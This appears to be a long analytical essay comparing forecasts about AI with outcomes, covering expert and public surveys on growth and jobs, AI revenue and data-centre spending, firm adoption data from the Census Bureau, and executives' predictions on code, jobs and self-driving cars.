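The groups' forecasts for the late 2020s are almost identical and close to Anthropic's "modest" scenario. Even if AI progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.3 percent a year, less than in Anthropic's "substantial" scenario. The groups differ clearly on the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, with the AI specialists' median 1.8 percentage points above the economists'. A typical economist's range for the same period is 6 points wide.

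Economists expect modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The reason they gave most often in their written explanations was that new technologies take a long time to spread, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers. Many economists therefore share at least part of the slow-diffusion view. The public gave rapid progress a higher chance (18.1 percent) than the economists (14 percent) or the superforecasters (12.6 percent).

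The forecasts also show no sharp rise in unemployment. The economists' median forecast for 2030 is 5 percent, or 6 percent in a rapid-AI scenario, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei described.

On work hours, the economists' median forecast for 2030 was 10.1 percent, which matches the public's forecast in the institute's panel but is below the 18 percent forecast by the panel's experts. The gap between the economists and those experts may come as much from differences in the survey as from the respondents' profession. Karger and colleagues started from an estimate of 3.35 percent for 2024 and also had respondents consider three scenarios for AI. Economists in the panel, moreover, mostly agreed with its other experts.

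*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question wording and respondents' tendency to stay close to any number they are shown. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or 3 percent, finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers weighted the responses to correct for this, which had little effect on the results. But this weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion. If economists who find AI exciting are more willing to spend eight hours on the survey, the medians may be too high. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, and the researchers suspect that this may have kept some forecasts close to those rates.

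### Between groups and within them

Two people can give different forecasts because they disagree, but each may also be unsure of their own. To separate these, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economists' forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean):

total variance = average variance of each person's own forecast + variance of the means of different people's forecasts.

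For growth in the late 2020s, 84 percent of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty and 16 percent from disagreement between them. Disagreement accounted for a larger share in some other forecasts, reaching 40 percent for labour force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) in 2050. Across the institute's panel, Murphy and colleagues put the split at 49 percent uncertainty and 51 percent disagreement. The panel's questions covered newer subjects that lack long historical series, such as AI companionship and scores on difficult mathematics problems.

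The group medians allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement lies between professions, which neither split shows. For growth in the late 2040s, the four medians have a variance of about 0.045 squared percentage points, while the economists' individual forecasts have a variance of about 0.92. If forecasts vary as much within the other groups as they do among economists, differences between professions account for about 5 percent of the disagreement. For the late 2020s, they account for less than 1 percent. These percentages are approximate because the calculation treats medians as means.

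The panel's results are similar. Its organisers compared different kinds of experts in 408 ways and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, when chance would produce about 20. The gap between experts and the public is larger but still modest. If one expert and one member of the public are picked at random, the expert apparently expects faster progress in about 58 cases out of 100, compared with 50 if the two groups were identical.

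Opinions about whether AI will be good for people differ much more. Stanford HAI reports that 73 percent of AI experts are positive about its effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the American public. The answers reflect judgements as well as forecasts, so two people who expect the same unemployment rate could still answer differently.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The largest gap between groups appears in a survey that Anthropic ran in August 2026 and published in October. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff.

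| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

The first row is the cleanest comparison, because both groups were judging the same event. In the next two rows, people answered about their own jobs. Many Anthropic employees write software, which AI already does well, while the public includes nurses and lorry drivers. Two people with identical views about AI could therefore give very different answers. The public's figure in the last row covers only people who use AI at work. The survey's figures of 28 and 75 percent are also for what AI *could* do, so they are not comparable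 with the panel's forecast of 18 percent for actual use.

The survey of Anthropic's staff is compatible with the panel's finding that industry experts differ little from others. The panel's industry experts come from many companies, and only about a quarter of them work for one of five leading AI developers. Anthropic's staff see the company's models early and gain if it succeeds, so a survey of them alone cannot show whether their forecasts reflect inside knowledge or hope.

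Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. They suggest that the groups disagree about what AI can do rather than about how the economy works. Karger and colleagues found almost the opposite among economists, who disagreed much more about the effects of a given level of AI than about how likely that level was. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns a gap between two groups and the second concerns the spread of opinion within one profession. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that economists who read the same description of rapid progress may have pictured different AI systems.

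Anthropic also fed the answers into its own economic model. According to the Korean summary, the model gave American growth in 2030 of 5.4 percent for the median member of the public and 17.1 percent for the median employee. Karger and colleagues instead asked the public about growth directly, and the median answer was 2.4 percent a year for 2025–2029. The periods and samples differ, but much of the gap between 2.4 and 5.4 percent probably comes from the model, which turns people's beliefs about their own work into growth forecasts they may not share.

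## Which way did forecasts of AI capability, spending and user numbers miss?

The surveys mostly ask about 2030 and later, but other forecasts about AI can already be checked. Forecasts of what AI companies would earn and what cloud companies would spend on data centres were far too low, even when enthusiasts made them. Forecasts of test scores were too low in 2022, but by 2025 the people most excited about AI got many of them about right. Some forecasts were too high, including OpenAI's targets for ChatGPT's users and for an agent it launched in 2025.

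### The same people on AI and on climate technology

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology.

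Three of the AI questions were about the best scores that language models would reach on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

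| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts are probabilities, so they don't convert into signed errors, but AI did better on all four than either group thought likely. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because they all stem from the same improvement in language models.

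The institute gives figures for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and for the carbon dioxide that machines capture from the air.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome | Signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen cost per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | +0.5 and +0.8 |
| Captured CO₂, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −3.5 and −4.1 |

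Both rows show too much optimism, because hydrogen cost more than forecast.

The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, so looking only at the AI questions would overstate the specialists' skill at forecasting technology.

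"Climate technology" is also too broad a label for the second result. Hydrogen and carbon capture fell short of nearly everyone's forecasts in those years, while solar power exceeded them. If the tournament had asked about solar additions, its participants' forecasts might well have been too low, as the IEA's was that year.

Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, but it also did no better than extending the trend.

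Specialists were still underestimating AI in late 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent at the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, so the signed error for 2026 is at least +0.86. A reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, two lucky solutions would change the score a lot, but luck is unlikely to explain reaching the 2030 forecast so soon.

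### Forecasters who expected fast change

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the public to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Its 421 respondents, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, were an unusual group. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

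| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | −0.08 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | +0.28 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | +0.19 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.02 |
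| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.64 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | −1.2 |

The respondents were good at forecasting test scores. It helped that OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, so people who answered after that news had a more current score to start from. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to hide high scores because a model that is good at hacking would bring bad publicity, and others did not extend the existing trend.

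Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The two camps gave different forecasts, at least on FrontierMath, but one year of results was not enough to show which camp forecast better. Short-run accuracy is therefore limited evidence about either camp's long-run views. In the tournament, too, participants' accuracy had almost no link to their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

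The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the pace of change in 2025 at about 65 percent of that in the group's own AI 2027 scenario, so a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent, an error of −0.13. It also predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October.

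The 65 percent figure depends partly on how the group averages its predictions. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so a plain average gives a pace of 75 percent. The group averages over categories instead, because it considers computing power less important than its share of the predictions would suggest. It also found a mistake in the original graph of how long a task AI could complete. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but 104 percent of the pace in a corrected version of the model. These choices don't look self-serving, since the group's main result is the less flattering average.

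Three of the group's staff also entered the AI Digest survey and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their worst answers, on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, were too high because they expected faster progress than occurred.

### Revenue

Even these forecasters greatly underestimated revenue. They were forecasting annualised revenue, or the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the starting figure by the growth they expected, the error of +0.64 splits into +0.31 for the outdated starting figure and +0.33 for underestimated growth. Modellers of solar costs made the same two mistakes. AI 2027 was closer, forecasting $18 billion for the leading company at the end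 of 2025, when OpenAI's figure was about $20 billion.

Anthropic underestimated its own revenue by more. According to Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025), the company had an internal goal of $9 billion in annualised revenue for the end of 2025, which it met. Its base case for the end of 2026 was $20 billion. Annualised revenue passed $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

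Early in 2026, Anthropic raised its revenue forecast for the year to as much as $18 billion and expected $55 billion in 2027, The Information reported. But it took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second (Fortune, 2026), and $17 billion in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $33 billion in nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, close to what the company expected for 2027.

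| Forecast | Maker | Value | Outcome so far | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, annualised, end of 2025 | Anthropic, October 2025 | $9 billion | about $9 billion | 0 |
| Anthropic, annualised, end of 2026 | Anthropic, October 2025 | $20 billion | $65 billion (July) | +1.2 |
| Anthropic, revenue in 2026 | Anthropic, early 2026 | up to $18 billion | $33 billion (nine months) | at least +0.6 |
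| Anthropic, revenue in 2026 | Market analysts, February 2026 | $15–20 billion | $33 billion (nine months) | at least +0.5 |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of 2026 | Attendees at an AI conference | $30 billion | $50 billion (October) | +0.5 |

The analysts' forecast comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, and the conference survey from The Verge. The same analysts expected OpenAI to take in nearly $40 billion in 2026. Its run rate rose from about $20 billion to $50 billion over the year, so its total should be around $35 billion, slightly below their forecast. Their Anthropic forecast, published the same day, was badly wrong.

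A company that is about to sell shares has a good reason to give investors a number it can beat. Anthropic's internal planning was more ambitious. Dario Amodei said in an interview that VentureBeat covered that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x", which was the first quarter's growth at an annual rate. Tenfold growth from $9 billion would be $90 billion. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, only slightly above the July run rate, which suggests that growth slowed sharply over the summer. The planning figure may therefore turn out too high, even though the figure for investors was much too low.

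Extending the trend would have worked better than nearly all of these forecasts. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $30 billion at the start of 2026. Continued growth at that rate, about 3.8-fold a year, would give $113 billion at the end of 2026. The total is already $118 billion, with $50 billion from OpenAI and $68 billion from Anthropic. The companies expected their growth to slow. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold or less.

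You and Bye call a slowdown the natural assumption for companies of this size. They calculate that revenue that triples every year would equal the current world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow before then. They suggest that it did not slow in 2026 because coding agents had become good enough for many more jobs around the end of 2025. This could have started a new S-curve on top of the old one, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. A forecaster who fitted a single curve to earlier products would have predicted saturation too early.

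### When the same revenue is $50 billion or $70 billion

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to accounting. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Anthropic's models, Anthropic can record all $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

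AI 2027 put the leading company at $55 billion a year in 2026. That is slightly too high by OpenAI's own count (an error of −0.10) and too low by Anthropic's method (+0.24). The +0.34 difference on the signed-error scale comes from the counting method rather than a failed forecast, and it is more than twice the gap between the lowest and highest counts of solar additions in 2025. Forecasts that add the two companies together, such as the one in the AI Digest survey, mix both methods.

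### Users and agents

OpenAI did overestimate its user numbers. It aimed for ChatGPT to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million in late February 2026, so the signed error was −0.1 or slightly worse. OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained business customers. It dismissed the Wall Street Journal's original report as "prime clickbait", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. But figures that OpenAI later shared internally showed ChatGPT still approaching a billion weekly users seven months after the target date, The Information reported.

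At the end of July OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion "active users", a figure that covered all its products, including its coding tool Codex, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg, put ChatGPT alone at more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December, over 100 million of them paying.

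A company may set a target to make its staff work harder, so a target is not quite a forecast. Still, OpenAI missed its user target in a period when almost everyone was underestimating AI revenue. Revenue also depends on how much each user brings in, so it can diverge from user numbers. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a third between February and December, while OpenAI's run rate went up two and a half times in 2026. Most of the extra revenue must have come from customers who paid more, such as businesses, rather than from new users.

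ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks such as building a financial model or buying ingredients for a dinner party, missed by much more. OpenAI wanted 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. The Information reports that it peaked at four million paying users around its launch, out of 680 million weekly ChatGPT users, and fell below one million within a few months. Even if the goal covered only ChatGPT's 35 million paying users, the agent met it briefly and then fell below 3 percent, an error of about −1.2. OpenAI halved the revenue it expected from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion.

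By September of the same year, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was already earning more than $500 million a year. AI 2027 had described this split, with personal assistants struggling to find users while specialised coding agents changed their professions. The IEA's and Greenpeace's forecasts were likewise much less accurate for solar plants with mirrors than for solar panels. The categories "AI agents" and "solar power" are too broad for their forecasts to have a single direction of error.

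### Capital spending

The closest parallel to the flat solar projections is Wall Street's forecasts of capital spending by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, which goes mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' average forecast implied growth of about 20 percent for the year, but actual growth was above 50 percent both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives spending of $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Growth of 20 percent would have meant about $185 billion in 2024 and $289 billion in 2025.

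Analysts kept raising their spending forecasts for 2026. The average forecast rose by $127 billion during a single earnings season early that year, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. Vanguard's figure for the whole of 2026 is $777 billion, which is still partly an estimate.

| Spending in | Date of the consensus | Consensus | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Start of 2024 | about $185 billion | $241 billion | +0.27 |
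| 2025 | Start of 2025 | about $289 billion | $416 billion | +0.36 |
| 2026 | Autumn 2025 | $465 billion | about $777 billion | +0.51 |
| 2026 | December 2025 | $527 billion | about $777 billion | +0.39 |
| 2026 | Early 2026 | $667 billion | about $777 billion | +0.15 |

This meets both tests for systematic bias. The analysts made the same mistake in 2025 after seeing what had happened in 2024, and again in 2026, and the direction of their next revision was predictable. Goldman Sachs came close to predicting it in December 2025, when it wrote that the size of earlier investment booms left room for another $200 billion in 2026. That would have brought the total to about $727 billion, only about 6 percent below the latest figure.

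The analysts' longer forecasts look even more like Hoekstra's chart. In Vanguard's data, spending jumps to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays at $1.1 or $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts were not required to assume current law, and their clients lose money when the forecasts are wrong, so official caution cannot explain their errors, just as it could not explain BNEF's on solar power. Goldman Sachs thinks the consensus for 2027 is probably too low.

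Independent commentators did not do much better. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee predicted that spending would exceed $500 billion but grow less than it had in 2025. Spending did exceed $500 billion, but if Vanguard's figure is correct, it grew 87 percent in 2026, compared with 73 percent the year before.

Still, a flat forecast for AI spending could turn out too high, whereas a flat forecast for solar panels in 2015 could not. Goldman Sachs calculated that the hyperscalers would match the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom, relative to the economy, if they spent $700 billion in 2026. They now appear to have passed that point. By early 2026 their planned spending was about 92 percent of the cash their businesses generated, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. Companies also buy data centres in the hope of future customers, so their spending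 reflects expected AI adoption as much as actual adoption.

### Electricity for data centres

Koomey, who criticised the IEA's flat solar projections, spent much of his career studying forecasts that were too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy might use half of America's electricity within a decade. By Koomey's estimate, data centres used about 2 percent in 2010, and adding every computer and network in the country would still leave the figure far below half. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that American data centres would use more than 100 TWh in 2011. Koomey's estimate for 2010 works out to roughly 75 TWh, which suggests an error of about −0.3. The recession after 2008 explains part of that error.

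In 2020 Eric Masanet, Koomey and others calculated in the journal Science that the world's data centres had used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6 percent more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown six and a half times. Popular estimates had assumed that electricity use would grow along with computing. In logarithms,

change in electricity = change in computing + change in electricity per unit of computing,

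which comes to +1.87 − 1.81 = +0.06. Forecasters who got the first term right but ignored the second would have been too high by a factor of six.

Forecasters of servers' electricity use were wrong for much the same reason as the solar modellers, because both underestimated how fast a technology would improve. Underestimating progress makes a forecast too low if progress raises the quantity being forecast, and too high if progress lowers it. Solar power exceeded forecasts because panels became cheaper, and servers used less electricity than forecast because they became more efficient.

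Since 2018, efficiency gains have no longer kept pace with demand for computing. The IEA projected in April 2025 that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. Even the low end of its range for the capacity of very large data centres in 2030 is well above the 36 GW of 2024. The older forecasts of data-centre electricity use that ran too high were a poor guide to this growth. The IEA published the 945 TWh figure before the cloud companies almost doubled their spending in 2026, so it now seems more likely to be too low than too high.

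## Which way did forecasts of AI use at work and its economic effects miss?

Forecasts of AI revenue and data-centre spending were mostly far too low, but forecasts of how quickly AI would change work have more often been too high, especially those by executives. The clearest test comes from ordinary firms, which have forecast their own use of AI since 2023.

### What firms expected of themselves

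Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms, asking whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Anyone can check each round's forecasts against the answers 13 rounds later. Firms have little reason to exaggerate on a government form, unlike most people who make forecasts about AI.

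Firms' forecasts of their own AI use in early autumn 2024 were too high. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024, and that firms' answers implied 6.6 percent by early autumn. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reported that the share grew by 68 percent, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was about 5.7 percent in September 2024. A forecast of no change from February would have been closer.

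Their later forecasts were better. The table gives the share of firms expected to use AI and the share that did.

| Forecast made | Expected | Due | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | Early autumn 2024 | about 5.7% | −0.15 |
| Early 2025 | about 9% | End of June 2025 | about 9% | 0 |
| September 2025 | about 14% | March 2026 | not comparable | none |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | May to July 2026 | 21.1% | −0.04 |
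| March and April 2026 | at most 23% | September and October 2026 | 24.1% | at least +0.05 |

The 22 percent comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The 2026 outcomes are averages of the rounds listed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Assuming no change would have been much worse here than trusting the firms, with an error of +0.17.

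For the last row, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives only a range. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. For the last four rounds of that period, the shares using it six months later were 23.8, 23.8, 24.6 and 24.2 percent, so all four forecasts were too low. The question's wording makes this slightly stronger evidence of underestimation, because a firm that tried AI in May and dropped it in July would have been right to answer yes but would not count as a user in October.

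Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, ran a fuller comparison for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles America's national accounts. They describe a learning curve in which firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average gap between expected and actual use at under 2 percentage points, with wide differences between industries. A 2-point gap is small now, but it was a large error in 2024, when fewer firms used AI. Expecting 22 percent and getting 20 is a log error of −0.10, while expecting 7 and getting 5 is −0.34.

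The size of the early miss is uncertain. The technology news site TechInformed, citing Highfill and Samuels' paper, reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. Bonney and colleagues' figures for September and February imply growth of 46 percent. Highfill and Samuels may have averaged over quarters or industries, which would smooth out some of the rise, but that is a guess.

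It is also too early to say that firms have learned to forecast. Highfill and Samuels want a longer series before they confirm it, and the spring 2026 rounds are slight evidence against it. Firms in finance and professional services, which already used AI heavily, underestimated their own growth in AI use even in their late-2025 forecasts. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, is more positive about firms' forecasts. He points out that their expectations began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use started rising faster.

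### A question that changed twice

Until September 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services". A firm that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and measured use rose from about 10 percent to 17.3 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses the old question left out, not to a surge in adoption.

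The rewording amounts to +0.55 on the signed-error scale, more than three times the largest forecasting error in the table. No survey round used both wordings, and according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, a government shutdown stopped data collection between 1 October and 13 November. The last figure from the old question and the first from the new one are therefore also weeks apart.

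This is why the forecast from September 2025 has no score. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives the last readings under the old wording as about 10 percent of firms using AI and 14 percent expecting to. In March 2026, when the forecast came due, about 19 percent said yes to the new question. Comparing this directly with the 14 percent forecast ignores the change in wording and gives an error of +0.31, which makes firms look too cautious. If the old question would still have counted 10 firms for every 17.3 that the new one did, the comparable figure is 11 percent and the error is −0.24, which makes firms look too hopeful. That ratio is uncertain, since Allen found that the jump between the two questions ranged from 47 percent in professional services to 159 percent in manufacturing.

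In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed its wording again, after an executive order renamed artificial intelligence. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) documents that the bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the old name. Measured use fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent in the first round and then rose to 25.0. Among health care and social assistance businesses it fell by three points in one round. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms are now unsure whether they use it, compared with the 10 or 11 percent that Allen gives for late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this rise in uncertainty. If it did, true use in October and November was somewhat higher than measured, and firms underestimated their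 own use by more than the table shows.

Even with stable wording, "the share of firms using AI" can mean very different things. For late 2025, Allen compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18 percent with 78 percent from a Federal Reserve survey of executives. The Census figure counts a bakery with three employees as much as a bank with 30,000, while the executives' survey weights firms by number of employees. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of American firms but have 56 percent of the jobs, and they use AI the most. Allen thinks this explains much of the gap. Executives may also feel pressure to say they use AI.

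In October 2023, the technology research company Gartner predicted that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models, or run applications built on them, by 2026. The forecast's score depends on how it is measured, and there is no fair way to choose between the scores. The prediction looks excellent against the 78 percent of American workers whose firms use some form of AI, but the error is −0.39 against the 54 percent whose firms use language models. The error is −0.68 if "enterprises" means firms with at least 250 employees, about 41 percent of which told the Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they used AI. Gartner's phrase "have used" also covers a firm that tried the technology once and abandoned it.

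### Executives on code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months (June to September 2025), and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve (March 2026).

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. His company, Anthropic, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the code the company added in September. Claude's share may have passed 90 percent some months earlier, but on that evidence the forecast came true up to 18 months after he made it, at a firm that builds coding agents and has a strong incentive to use them.

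Other firms were further below the forecast. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in autumn 2025 that AI generated about half of the company's new code, an error of −0.59 against the forecast of 90 percent. In April 2026 he put the share at 75 percent. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had put his company's share at 20 to 30 percent in April 2025. These companies measure the share in different ways, and all of them sell coding tools.

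Figures for everyone else are older. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of the Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub at the end of 2024. For AI to write 90 percent of the world's code by September 2025, that share would have had to triple in nine months.

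The forecast was too high, but it was more wrong about timing than about direction. Anyone who dismissed it as sales talk in 2025 would have been badly surprised by 2026. By contrast, Amodei's company underestimated its own 2026 revenue.

### Predictions about jobs

The best-known job forecast whose deadline has passed is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who also worked at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals had offered a record number of radiology training places that year and that vacancies were also at record levels. Reading scans takes up less than half of a radiologist's time, and hospitals order more scans when reading gets faster. Hinton has since said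 that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Altman hedged with "may", and some software companies surely did change, so his claim is wrong only if he meant companies in general, as most readers probably assumed.

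The Census Bureau has twice asked firms directly about AI's effect on their employment, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent of firms said that AI had increased their employment in the past six months, and 2.6 percent said that it had reduced it. Two years later, measured use of AI had grown several times over, partly because of the new wording, but these figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent.

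These are shares of firms, not of jobs, so a few very large firms could cut many jobs without changing the shares much, though Tabarrok found similar answers across firm sizes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* suggests that job cuts could become more common. Firms that use AI in more functions and invest more in reorganising around it are more likely to report job cuts, and most firms that use AI still use it in three functions or fewer.

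The more alarming forecasts cannot be checked yet. Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 20 percent unemployment has several years to run. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years and to raise productivity by 1.4 percent. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent, and nobody will know which group has the direction right until about the end of 2028.

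### Self-driving cars by 2020

An older set of AI forecasts came from carmakers and ride companies, which gave dates for self-driving cars between 2016 and 2019. All of those target dates have now passed.

| Maker and date | Forecast | What happened by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Self-driving cars in high volume in a ride service in 2021 | None; Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
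| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Almost none did |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxis |

A signed error can't be calculated when the outcome is zero, but later figures give a sense of scale. Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in the American market, had about 3,000 cars at the start of 2026. Musk's forecast of a million has an error of −5.8 against that fleet, which belongs to a different company and was counted six years after the forecast came due. Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas by February 2026. If all of them had been Lyft rides, they would have made up roughly 2 percent of Lyft's total, so Zimmer's forecast of a majority has an error of about −3 more than four years after it came due. Tesla started its own small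 service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

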